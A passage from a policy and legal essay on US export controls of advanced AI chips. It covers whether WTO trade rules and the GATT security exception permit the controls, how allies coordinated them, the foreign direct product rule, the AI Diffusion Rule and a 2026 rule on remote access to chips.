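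Some advice to the US government strengthens the suspicion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, recommended sorting countries into tiers and using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS wanted partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to include safeguards to prevent either from overtaking the United States in computing power. These measures may be sensible foreign policy, but they do not treat the buyers as parties to a common safety agreement.

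The United States already leads an AI framework that resembles a club. Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined it within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). This suggests that states with serious political differences can join the same arrangement. Whether the arrangement is fair depends on what members owe those outside it and how a country gets in.

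Supporters of the bargain can answer that limiting supply is not wrong in itself. Countries that fish the same sea limit their catch, and few people object if the quotas are fair and the fish are running out. An equivalent arrangement for chips would publish its entry conditions, apply production limits to the suppliers' own companies, and give other members a share of any extra profit from scarcity. O'Keefe also wants procedures that restrain the strongest members from acting alone. Without such terms, it would be fair to call the arrangement a cartel, even if the danger its members cited were real.

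### Ranking countries by power

Kumar admits that shared criteria would still sort countries, which is a problem for this view too. He notes in his Völkerrechtsblog article that nuclear-armed states sit permanently on the IAEA's governing board, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts their arsenals from the inspections that other states must accept. The strongest countries in AI would probably meet any entry conditions most easily.

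But conditions that a country can never meet are much worse than those it can meet by its own efforts. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, so it can never satisfy a rule that requires a test before 1967. A country can, however, work to meet a requirement for a competent AI regulator and secure data centres. Even the AI Diffusion Rule included a condition that governments could meet, though it rewarded loyalty to US policy more than safety. The rule would have capped most countries at about 50,000 H100-equivalent chips for 2025 to 2027, and a government could have doubled its cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls with American standards.

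Regulators and secure data centres are expensive, so a poor country could still fail a condition that looks neutral. The suppliers could pay for them as part of the benefits. This would keep countries from being excluded because they are poor, though Kenya would still have less influence than the United States.

### If China stays outside

China and France joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, more than twenty years after it took effect. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The treaty remained in force throughout, so an AI agreement would not need every important country to join at the start.

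However, China's absence would do more damage here. O'Keefe thinks his plan will be seriously weakened if China builds an independent chip industry and is not a member. China could then sell chips or offer models to countries that dislike the plan's conditions, and those countries would have much less to fear from exclusion. O'Keefe already expects the plan's benefits to compete with Chinese technological aid that comes with fewer conditions. A generous offer might win that competition for a while, especially if American chips remain better.

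He leaves open whether the agreement should admit only democracies. If it did, China could not join no matter what it did about safety, and would have good reason to undermine the agreement. Admitting China would mean supplying chips to a government that the present controls are meant to hold back, in return for inspections that might not catch it cheating. Someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that a Chinese lead is the main danger will find this a bad trade, but it may be acceptable to someone who is more afraid of an accident with powerful AI.

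Goldstein and Salib (2025) go further in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, proposing that both governments back a single laboratory. Neither would then need to fear that the other was secretly ahead. But every other country would face one supplier instead of two, and would need a guarantee more.

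## Do world trade rules permit the chip controls?

The United States and China both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), so they already have binding trade obligations to each other. Under the Nicaragua ruling, a state may stop trading whenever it likes unless a treaty requires it to continue, and the WTO agreements are such treaties. The most important rules for chips are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governments negotiated in 1947 and carried over into the WTO in 1995.

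When one WTO member complains about another's measure, a panel, normally of three trade specialists, decides whether the measure breaks a duty and whether an exception excuses it. The chip controls probably break a duty. Whether the national security exception excuses them is much less certain, and the US government denies that a panel may decide that question.

### Equal treatment and the ban on export restrictions

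Article I of the GATT requires "most-favoured-nation" treatment, which means that if a member gives an advantage to goods going to one country, it must give the same advantage to similar goods going to every other member. This applies to export formalities as well as tariffs. In late 2022 an American distributor needed a licence to send an H100 to Shenzhen but not to Amsterdam, and BIS normally reviewed applications for such licences with a presumption of denial.

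Article XI forbids members to prohibit or restrict exports except through taxes and similar charges, and it lists "export licences" among the forbidden methods.

On a plain reading, then, the controls break both articles. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, considers even this a close call, because no panel has decided whether an export control imposed for security breaks either one. Governments have used such controls for as long as the GATT has existed, and hardly anyone has complained. South Korea complained in 2019, after Japan tightened its licensing of three products, but withdrew the case in 2023. The United States could also argue that Article XI covers only licences that share out a quota, not licences that let officials check who the buyer is.

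Past rulings make that argument difficult. In 1988 a panel found that Japan had broken Article XI, partly by taking up to three months to issue export licences for semiconductors. A later panel, ruling on Indian import licences, held that a licensing requirement is a restriction if officials have discretion to refuse the licence. If a three-month delay counts as a restriction, a presumption of denial surely does too. China also would not have to prove that it lost a particular sale, because a WTO member can challenge the rule itself.

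The WTO's reporting rules also suggest that Article XI covers security controls. Since 2012 members have had to report all their quantitative restrictions and say which provision justifies each one. The WTO's guide lists the security exception among the possible justifications, which would make little sense if security controls were outside Article XI. Jaffe knows of no case in which the United States reported its chip controls.

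### The text of the security exception

Article XXI(b) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action falls into one of three categories. Part (i) covers nuclear materials. Part (ii) covers the arms trade, and trade in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". Part (iii) covers action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

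Most of the argument is about how much the words "which it considers" let a member decide for itself. They might let it decide only what is necessary, or also what its essential security interests are. On the widest reading, it also decides whether there is an emergency, or whether a shipment is meant for an army, so any member that invokes the exception wins. The United States takes this reading. In its summary of the US case in a dispute over goods from Hong Kong, *United States – Origin Marking Requirement* (2022), the Office of the US Trade Representative argued that the plain meaning of the text makes the exception "self-judging".

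The American officials who drafted the exception described it differently at the time. A Dutch delegate to the 1947 negotiations worried that it might be "a very big loophole". The American delegate answered that countries needed some latitude for real security measures, but not so much that they could pass off commercial measures as security. As an example of an emergency, the delegate gave the two years before the United States entered the Second World War, when the country kept its trade under rigid control because of the fighting in Europe. An Australian delegate asked whether the exception would be exempt from dispute settlement, and the American delegate said it would not.

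### Czechoslovakia, cheese and Nicaragua

Czechoslovakia was the first government to test the exception, in a complaint about American export controls. In 1948 the United States began requiring licences for exports to Europe of scarce or militarily important goods. It approved exports to the Western countries in the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for rebuilding Europe. It restricted exports to the East to keep back goods that would add significantly to Eastern Europe's "military potential".

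The Czechoslovak delegate replied that the GATT refers to a "military establishment", which is quite different from military potential. Almost anything can add to a country's military potential, including its workers and ordinary factories. The United States refused to name the goods it considered most strategic, but gave figures for the licences it had granted to show that it was not blocking peaceful trade.

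In June 1949 the GATT's members rejected the complaint by seventeen votes to one, with three abstentions. The British delegate said that "every country must be the judge in the last resort" of its own security. Governments that want to decide for themselves when the security exception applies still cite this vote, as Russia did seventy years later. But the voters were governments, several of which were receiving Marshall aid, and they gave no legal reasoning. They may have thought that nobody could review the American controls, or reviewed them and found them reasonable.

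Two years later the United States had much less success with its restrictions on dairy imports. Congress had imposed them under a law that called them necessary for "essential security interests" in "the existing emergency in international relations". Denmark's delegate endorsed a Canadian remark that national security seemed to have little to do with cheese. The State Department had already told Congress that the restrictions appeared to violate the GATT, and the Under Secretary of Agriculture had warned that other countries would use the same excuse against American farm products. The US government did not defend the restrictions as lawful. In 1952 the GATT members allowed the Netherlands to limit its imports of American flour in response, and they renewed the permission every year until 1959.

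When Nicaragua challenged the 1985 American embargo under the GATT, the United States accepted a panel only on the condition that it not examine the security exception. The panel therefore could not rule on whether the embargo was lawful, and no panel interpreted the exception for another three decades.

### What a panel reviews and what it leaves to the state

The first ruling on Article XXI concerned Russia. In 2016, two years after it annexed Crimea, Russia stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains from crossing its territory directly to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and banned some goods from crossing at all. When Ukraine complained to the WTO, Russia replied that the panel had no jurisdiction once a member had invoked Article XXI. The United States, which was not a party to the case, largely supported Russia's argument.

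The panel rejected that argument. Its report, the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), reasons that the three parts of Article XXI(b) exist to limit a member's discretion, and that they would limit nothing if each member decided for itself whether they applied. The panel then set out a test that divides the work between the panel and the state:

1. The panel decides whether the facts fit part (i), (ii) or (iii). An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic quarrels are not enough unless they raise defence interests or threaten public order.
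2. The state decides what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith. It may not take a trade interest and relabel it as security. It also has to describe the interests, in more detail the further the situation is from war.
3. The panel checks that the measure has a plausible link to those interests. The state fails only if the measure is so remote from the emergency that nobody could believe it was meant as protection.
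4. The state alone decides whether the measure is necessary.

Russia passed the test, although it was evasive about its reasons and at one stage gave the panel a "hypothetical" account of unrest in a neighbouring country. The panel found this just sufficient because the UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as involving armed conflict. The panel also said it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency.

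The test therefore requires much less than the six conditions of legitimacy. A state can pass it even if it caused the emergency, and without showing that its measure is proportionate or that no milder measure would work.

A government that invokes the security exception can still lose. In a 2020 case, Qatar complained about Saudi Arabia, which had cut off relations with it in 2017. Saudi Arabia had made it hard for Qataris to hire Saudi lawyers to defend their intellectual property, and had declined to prosecute a Saudi broadcaster that was pirating programmes licensed by a Qatari network. It relied on the security exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement, which is the same as the GATT's. The panel accepted that there was an emergency and excused the obstacles to hiring lawyers. It did not excuse the failure to prosecute, because it saw no plausible link between letting the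 piracy continue and protecting Saudis from terrorism.

The United States then lost a series of cases in December 2022. Four complainants, including China, had challenged President Trump's tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. In China's case, the panel found that the evidence did not show a war or other emergency when the United States imposed the tariffs (WTO, 2022). Twelve days later, another panel ruled on a labelling rule for Hong Kong. After Beijing tightened its control of the territory, the United States had required goods made there to carry the label "China". According to *United States–Origin Marking Requirement*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, the panel found that the rule treated Hong Kong's goods less favourably than others and that the United States had not shown an emergency.

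USTR (2022) rejected the steel rulings on the day they appeared. Its spokesperson said the United States had held for over 70 years that the WTO could not review national security issues. That claim is hard to reconcile with what the American delegate told the Australians in 1947.

### China's complaint

China requested WTO consultations with the United States over the chip controls (case DS615) on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings. It revised its complaint in February 2023 and expanded it in September 2023 and January 2025, as BIS extended the controls. China relies mainly on Articles I and XI, but also alleges that BIS told some companies about the new requirements before publishing them and administers the rules unfairly.

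Consultations are the first stage of a WTO case. If they fail, the complainant can ask for a panel after 60 days. There was still no panel when Jaffe wrote, more than three years after China filed, and USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the dispute as pending.

China argues that the United States uses security as a cover for keeping its technological lead. It points out that the US control list covers some 2,800 items, against about 1,800 under multilateral treaties and regimes. The United States therefore controls many items that other countries have not agreed to control, but this does little to show whether the chip controls break trade rules. The GATT does not require a member to get other countries' agreement before it uses the security exception, and a panel would examine the measures being challenged, not the length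 of the list.

The United States agreed to consultations but maintained that national security is a political matter the WTO cannot review. It let Taiwan join the talks because of Taiwan's large share of the chip industry, and turned Russia away, citing the invasion of Ukraine.

China has its own reasons to be cautious, since a ruling that sharply narrowed the security exception would bind China too. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military uses, to the United States in response to new chip controls. It later suspended some of these restrictions, but it may want to use the exception again. In the Russian case, China told the panel to use "extreme caution" and referred to each member's "sole discretion" over its own security interests.

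### Chips and the supply of armies

If a panel did hear the case, part (ii) would probably be the United States' best defense. The Hong Kong panel observed that this part refers to a kind of trade rather than a grave situation, so the United States would not have to prove that its relations with China had reached a crisis.

An H100 is not a weapon, so the question is whether selling one to a Chinese buyer is trade carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". "Indirectly" clearly covers a sale to a middleman buying for the army, and very likely covers a sale to a cloud company that plans to rent the chips to the army. A sale to a car maker is harder to include, because even if the car maker resells the chips to a weapons laboratory a year later, nobody had that purpose at the time of the original sale.

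The strict reading depends on the word "purpose". Svetlicinii and Su (2024), in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, argue that the restricting state must prove that the goods are traded for military use. They call this the purpose test and see it as a safeguard against abuse. On this reading, the United States could justify blocking sales to the weapons laboratory and perhaps the cloud company, but it would struggle to justify requiring a licence for every buyer in China.

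In 2021 Kentaro Ikeda proposed a looser reading based on risk, which Jaffe finds persuasive. A panel would consider how likely the goods are to reach an army, how militarily sensitive and how widely used they are, and whether the restricting state is involved in military tension. Ikeda thought chips built to military specifications could count as "implements of war", while good commercial chips would need closer examination. Jaffe cites a January 2024 Reuters report that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls, and concludes that even a ban on ordinary commercial chips would probably qualify.

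Such reports show that the risk is real. Whether they justify a ban on everyone depends on how closely the measure must fit its aim. The 2019 panel said that the words "relating to", which introduce part (ii), require a "close and genuine relationship of ends and means". The United States could say that China's army buys through civilian firms, so only a general rule can keep the chips from it. China could answer as Czechoslovakia did in 1949. If the mere possibility of diversion is enough, the exception also covers steel, lorries and antibiotics, and the word "purpose" does not limit it.

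China's answer fits the text better. The 1949 vote does not refute it, because the 2019 panel surveyed seventy years of such episodes and found no agreed practice on what the exception means. One of BIS's reasons, keeping chips out of surveillance systems, also goes beyond part (ii), because a police force is not obviously a military establishment.

The United States has itself argued for a narrow reading of the security exception when its exporters were losing sales. From 2003 it complained that Brazil was restricting imports of certain lithium compounds on the ground that lithium can be used to produce nuclear energy. American officials called this explanation "tenuous" and suspected protectionism, since American industry used the compounds only commercially. The European Union made a similar complaint about Brazil's controls on nitrocellulose, which is an explosive in some forms and an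 ingredient of nail varnish in others. It said the exception covered goods that supply a military establishment, "but not to the non-military industrial sector". To defend the chip controls, the United States would have to explain why dual-use chips differ from dual-use lithium.

The difficulty of proof would also help the United States. Article XXI(a) lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests, and the best evidence that a particular cloud company serves the army is likely to be secret intelligence. Svetlicinii and Su worry that a panel faced with such secrecy would accept weak evidence, and that the purpose test would then rule out very few controls.

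The October 2022 rule's controls on chips for Chinese supercomputers have the best chance of being justified under part (ii), at least where the computers serve weapons research. Its general licence requirement for advanced chips is the most vulnerable to legal challenge.

### Rivalry and emergency

The United States could also invoke part (iii), but it would have to show that BIS issued the rule during an emergency in international relations. All its past attempts to rely on that part have failed.

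The best evidence comes from August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. China responded by firing missiles into the sea around the island and breaking off several channels of military dialogue with the United States. BIS published the rule two months later. The 2019 panel's definition includes "heightened tension or crisis" and latent armed conflict, and a lawyer could plausibly say that describes the Taiwan Strait. The interests involved are certainly military, unlike those in the dispute over Hong Kong's labels, which was about political freedom.

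The Hong Kong panel defined an emergency more strictly, as a situation of the utmost gravity amounting to "a breakdown or near-breakdown in the relations between states". US–China relations in October 2022 did not seem to meet that definition. The two presidents met in Bali the following month, and trade in goods between their countries reached a record of about $690 billion that year. Panels do not have to follow earlier panels' rulings, so the outcome might depend on which definition the next panel preferred.

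The controls have also lasted a long time for an emergency measure. The American delegate's example in 1947 lasted about two years and involved a war. *If I Were an Appellate Body* (2023), an essay on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, criticises the Hong Kong panel for treating an emergency as a point in time and not considering how long a breakdown may last. Under WTO rules, a member that does not want to apply the agreements to another can normally opt out only when one of them joins. If a decades-long rivalry counted as an emergency throughout, the exception would let members opt out at any time.

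The United States would probably lose on part (iii) under the Hong Kong definition and might win under the Russian one. Jaffe also expects part (iii) to be the greatest difficulty for the United States, and considers its success on the exception as a whole somewhere between likely and a close call.

### Good faith and a plausible link

If the panel decided that the controls fit part (ii) or (iii), the United States would then have to name its essential security interests in good faith. Jaffe notes that no state has yet failed this requirement. BIS has published its reasons at length, giving far more explanation than Russia did.

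China would say that the real US interest in the chip controls is commercial. It quotes the 2018 Act that gives BIS its powers, which makes it US policy to preserve leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead also supports this argument. The 2019 panel's "glaring example" of bad faith was a state that relabels as security interests the trade interests it had agreed to handle within the world trade system. An interest in out-competing Chinese chip makers would be a trade interest of that kind.

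China's case is difficult because a lead in computing can be both a trade interest and a security interest. A state that has only a trade interest fails the good-faith test, but the test offers no obvious way to deal with a state that has both, and no ruling so far would require a panel to determine which mattered more to the officials concerned. The terms on which the United States later agreed to sell some chips to China may cast more doubt on its good faith than anything it said in 2022.

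The plausible link is the easiest requirement to meet. Saudi Arabia failed it because letting a broadcaster pirate football matches does nothing against terrorism. Keeping advanced chips from China can obviously slow down its military AI, even if it also slows down much else. The panel would then have to end its review, because the United States decides for itself whether the controls are necessary.

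Articles I and XI plainly cover chips shipped from California. It is less clear how they apply to chips that never pass through the United States, as when BIS uses the foreign direct product rule to stop a factory in Taiwan from selling to Shenzhen. Jaffe leaves the legality of such controls for further study.

### An appeal with nobody to hear it

A WTO ruling against the United States would probably have no legal effect, because the United States could appeal it to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear appeals. The body is meant to have seven members, with three hearing each appeal. Governments appoint them by consensus, so any one government can block an appointment. The United States has done so since 2017, under presidents of both parties. The body has had too few members to hear a new appeal since December 2019, and the last member's term ended in November 2020.

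US complaints about the Appellate Body go well beyond security. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* lists objections that the body ignored its deadlines, re-examined facts that panels had settled, and treated its earlier decisions as binding precedent. Some other governments shared parts of this criticism but did not want to shut the body down.

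A government that loses a WTO case can block the ruling by appealing. Members adopt a panel's report almost automatically if nobody appeals, but they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending, and appeals now stay pending indefinitely. Farge and Blenkinsop (2022), in *WTO finds US metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified*, described this as sending a ruling into a "legal void". The United States did this in the steel cases. As the law firm Wiley explained in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, the appeal ensured that the rulings would not force the country to change its tariffs.

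China and the European Union are among the WTO members that have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead of the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear them. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement would not help in DS615. If China lost, it too could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body.

WTO members promised in 2022 to have a fully working dispute settlement system again by 2024 but missed the date, partly because of the security exception. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, written before the WTO's ministerial conference of February 2024, reported that the United States had made whether panels may review the exception a key sticking point in the talks. Wiley's note adds that the United States planned to seek an "authoritative interpretation" from the members. That would require a three-quarters majority, and many members have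 argued before panels that the exception is open to review.

Another kind of claim may avoid this dispute. In 1947 the American delegate told the conference that a member harmed by a genuine security measure could not say the other had broken the rules, but should still be able to seek "redress of some kind". WTO law still lets a member ask for compensation if a lawful measure takes away a benefit it reasonably expected from the agreements, and the other side does not have to withdraw the measure. This comes close to the view that a government may withhold a technology if it gives something in return, and a panel would not have to second-guess American intelligence. But successful claims of this kind have nearly always come from exporters who lost the value of a tariff cut. China wants to import chips, and it would have to show that the United States had led it to expect that American companies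 would keep selling them.

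## Does agreement among states supply the authority?

The number of governments that share a security concern does not matter under world trade law, so China's complaint that the United States controls far more items than other countries do would probably not sway a WTO panel. The complaint matters more for legitimacy. When several governments with different interests restrict the same goods, their agreement is some evidence that the danger is real. Agreement also makes it harder for any one government to use the controls for its own advantage.

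Agreement can also change what is lawful. Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state that validly consents to another state's act cannot later call that act a wrong. If the Netherlands lets American officials decide which machines a Dutch factory may export, the United States does not wrong the Netherlands by deciding. But the Netherlands can waive only its own rights, so if the controls break a duty that the United States owes to China, the consent of allies does not excuse the breach.

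### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed on export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in Paris in 1950. CoCom had no treaty and met in secret. Its members, 17 by the end, decided unanimously what to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China. A member that wanted an exception for a sensitive item needed the others' approval.

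The United States put pressure on its allies from the start. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end American aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Even so, the allies sometimes refused. CoCom's limits on trade with China were stricter than those on trade with the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain announced it would drop the difference. Most other members soon did the same, against American wishes.

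In 1982, without its allies' agreement, the Reagan administration barred European companies that used American technology from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to fulfil their contracts anyway, and a Dutch court would not accept the American order as an excuse for failing to deliver. The United States lifted the ban after about five months. CoCom's members were able to refuse, so their agreement on other occasions is some evidence that they consented freely.

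CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996 with Russia among its founders. In his Völkerrechtsblog article, Kumar counts this as progress because Wassenaar let in more countries and published its lists. Wassenaar was also looser, since each government decided for itself whether to license a listed item and no longer needed the other members' approval.

Adding an item to the lists still takes consensus. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* found that there is usually one chance a year to add an item, and that the process can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Russia has effectively blocked new entries for emerging technologies, including advanced chips, since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

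Defenders of the American controls often cite this deadlock, which explains why the United States stopped waiting for Wassenaar. But the other members might not have approved the October 2022 rule even if Russia had stood aside. Under Wassenaar's founding document, the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Members could have listed advanced chips and required a licence to export them to any country, but they could not have adopted a control directed at China.

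### What the allies adopted instead

Governments that wanted new controls began to coordinate without Russia, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". Each government adds similar items to its own control list under its own law. The most important case is the deal the United States reportedly made with the Netherlands and Japan in early 2023 on chipmaking machines.

| Government | Main measures | Legal basis |
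|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Licences for advanced chip-making machines since September 2023, extended to more machines in 2024 and 2025 | Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for public security or human rights |
| Japan | Licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment since July 2023 | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 |
| European Union | A common list that all members apply. Since November 2025 it has included quantum computers, chip-making equipment and some advanced chips that Wassenaar had not approved | The dual-use regulation of 2021 |
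| South Korea | Limits on transfers of sensitive industrial technology to mainland China | Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology |
| Taiwan | Copies the lists of export control groups to which it does not belong, restricts help for China's chip industry and, since June 2025, requires licences for exports to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC | Foreign Trade Act and separate rules on dealings with mainland China |

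These measures support the American controls less than the length of the table suggests. The Dutch and Japanese rules cover the machines that make chips, not the AI chips themselves. When CSIS surveyed the allies in March 2025, none had a China-wide control on advanced chips, though Taiwan was a partial exception. The EU's new entries apply to exports to any country outside the Union, and national officials decide on each licence.

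Even on chip-making machines, the allies agreed to less than Washington wanted. Kevin Wolf, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, listed the gaps for a Senate committee in February 2023. Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help Chinese factories make advanced chips. Neither government was blacklisting particular Chinese companies, and neither had a control aimed at China's efforts to build its own machines. American exporters applying for a licence to sell to China normally faced a presumption of denial, which Japan decided not to adopt.

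The allies also differ from the United States about the danger. In October 2022, BIS told US citizens and companies that helping China produce advanced chips "could involve 'support'" for weapons of mass destruction. The allied governments that CSIS studied do not treat such help as related to these weapons. This may be partly because their laws give them less freedom to do so. But if agreement matters because it shows that other states have examined the threat and reached the same view, this difference makes the allies' agreement count for less.

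American officials wanted allied controls mainly to make their own controls effective. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure" China could not buy the same goods from Japan, Korea or Europe. That is a sensible reason to seek partners, and it explains why Washington kept pushing for more controls when an ally hesitated. A government seeking an independent opinion on the controls would have had less reason to push.

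As the Netherlands moved closer to the American position, China's ambassador there warned that doing so would "not be without consequences". The Dutch government went ahead despite that risk, which is some evidence that it was sincere.

The licensing of two older ASML machines best shows how free the Dutch were. In October 2023 BIS claimed control over the machines, although ASML builds them in the Netherlands. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for them, and ASML has since applied to The Hague instead of Washington. Dutch officials now make the decision, and Dutch courts can review it. But the United States had already imposed its control, so the Dutch government was choosing who would issue the licences. It could no longer ensure on its own that the machines stayed uncontrolled.

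Seeking agreement also delayed the controls, and Chinese companies used the time to stock up on chip-making equipment. Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's rules started in July and the Dutch ones in September. China imported $5 billion of the equipment in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Anyone who wants the United States to wait for its allies has to accept some stockpiling of this kind.

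### A chip made in Taiwan

BIS does not always need an ally's agreement, because it claims authority over many goods that never enter the United States. Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, which will make it in Taiwan and ship it to Shenzhen. The buyer is Chinese, the manufacturer is Taiwanese, and nothing crosses an American border. BIS reaches the sale through the foreign direct product rule, which works roughly like this:

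1. BIS looks for an American link in how the factory made the chip. The link exists if the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if the factory's main equipment is. TSMC uses American design software and American machines, as every maker of advanced chips does at some stage.
2. BIS checks whether the chip's TPP score is high enough for control.
3. BIS looks at the destination. The rule on advanced chips now applies worldwide, so the chip is subject to US regulations wherever it goes.
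4. BIS then applies the ordinary licensing rules. TSMC needs a licence to send the chip to Shenzhen, but would not normally need one to send it to a German company in Germany.

If TSMC ignored the rule, BIS could put it on the Entity List and cut it off from the American machines and software it depends on.

BIS extended this authority in December 2024 through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). It claimed control over certain foreign chip-making machines if they contained any amount of US-origin chips, and it counted a chip as US-origin if American machines had helped to make it. CSIS observes that practically every chip in the world meets that definition. BIS exempted machines shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. It did not exempt South Korea, but left open the possibility of an exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls.

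Supporters of the foreign direct product rule can point to Japan's experience without one. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for three materials that South Korea's chip makers needed. Japan had no equivalent rule, and Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. American chip companies could likewise avoid a purely domestic control by making the goods abroad.

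This shows that the rule is useful, but a government can find a rule useful without having the authority to make it. *Legality, Legitimacy, and Accountability* (Gordon, 2025) introduces a collection in which the legal scholar Pierre-Emmanuel Dupont reviews the law on this point. Dupont broadly shares the common objection that a state may not regulate foreigners abroad. US officials would answer that they are regulating goods with American technology in them, not foreigners. The European governments rejected much the same answer in 1982.

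If Taiwan's government agrees to the control, the objection on Taiwan's behalf largely disappears. Taiwan has put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list, and it has its own reasons to keep advanced chips from China, which claims the island and threatens to take it by force. But Taiwan also relies on the United States for weapons, so its failure to protest against the foreign direct product rule is weak evidence of what it would choose if it were safer.

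South Korea has even less room to object. Samsung and SK Hynix, its two largest chip makers, use American machines in their memory-chip factories in China. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would end the companies' standing permission to send these machines there, and for 2026 they needed a yearly approval instead. The South Korean government can still object to American policy, but it has to consider how doing so might affect the next renewal.

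### Three tiers of countries

In its last days, the Biden administration made the broadest American attempt to decide who gets advanced chips. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups.

The first group consisted of the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada, which could buy the chips with few restrictions. The third group consisted of 23 countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, for which BIS would deny export licenses by default. Every other country was in the middle group and faced a national cap on chips.

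BIS did not negotiate this classification with the countries it classified. It placed Poland, a NATO ally, in the middle group and Germany in the first, although both belong to the EU's single market. The European Commission publicly objected to the different treatment of EU members. BIS invited comments, but as Kumar says, a comment period gave foreign governments no real way to contest the ranking itself.

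The tiers were arguably more open than what came before, because BIS published the list and a government in the middle group knew it could double its cap by aligning its export controls with American ones. But a country that disagreed with Washington about China could not double its cap this way, even if its security was excellent.

Complaints from companies and allied governments may have helped persuade the Trump administration not to enforce the rule in May 2025, although the administration had its own reasons to want more chip sales. Morrison Foerster notes that the formal repeal in November 2026 kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which is the part of the system that reaches furthest into other countries.

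### The rule of November 2026

The repeal came in the same document as a set of new controls. BIS filed that document, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. According to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS sought no comments beforehand. Foreign governments and companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

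The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says these five present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The rule also restores older licence requirements for three country groups, including D:5.

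Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in the five countries if the seller meets reporting requirements. Google can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company building the same data centre needs one. US authorities can inspect and punish American companies more easily, which could help justify the exemption. But it also gives those companies an advantage over local ones in the local market, and it is based on a company's nationality instead of its security record.

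A separate control covers data centres anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Since an H100 scores 15,832, the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

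A Chinese customer can therefore rent about 760 H100s at one data centre before the requirement applies, or fewer if the chips are newer and faster. BIS adds up the chips at data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between them. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier for the Kenyan order, 758 H100s would take a little over two years to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, so the limit is well below what a developer would want for a frontier model.

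The data-centre control also applies after the chips have arrived. An operator in Johor that bought 2,000 H100s for Malaysian banks would need a licence before renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, even though no chip would move. Operators that already provide such a service must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show customers.

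This was a sharp change for operators. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. Companies and host governments had invested in data centres on that understanding. Morrison Foerster adds that the new rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements were legal.

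The rule also makes it harder for certain chip designers to use a foreign factory. BIS presumes that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise. The rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based.

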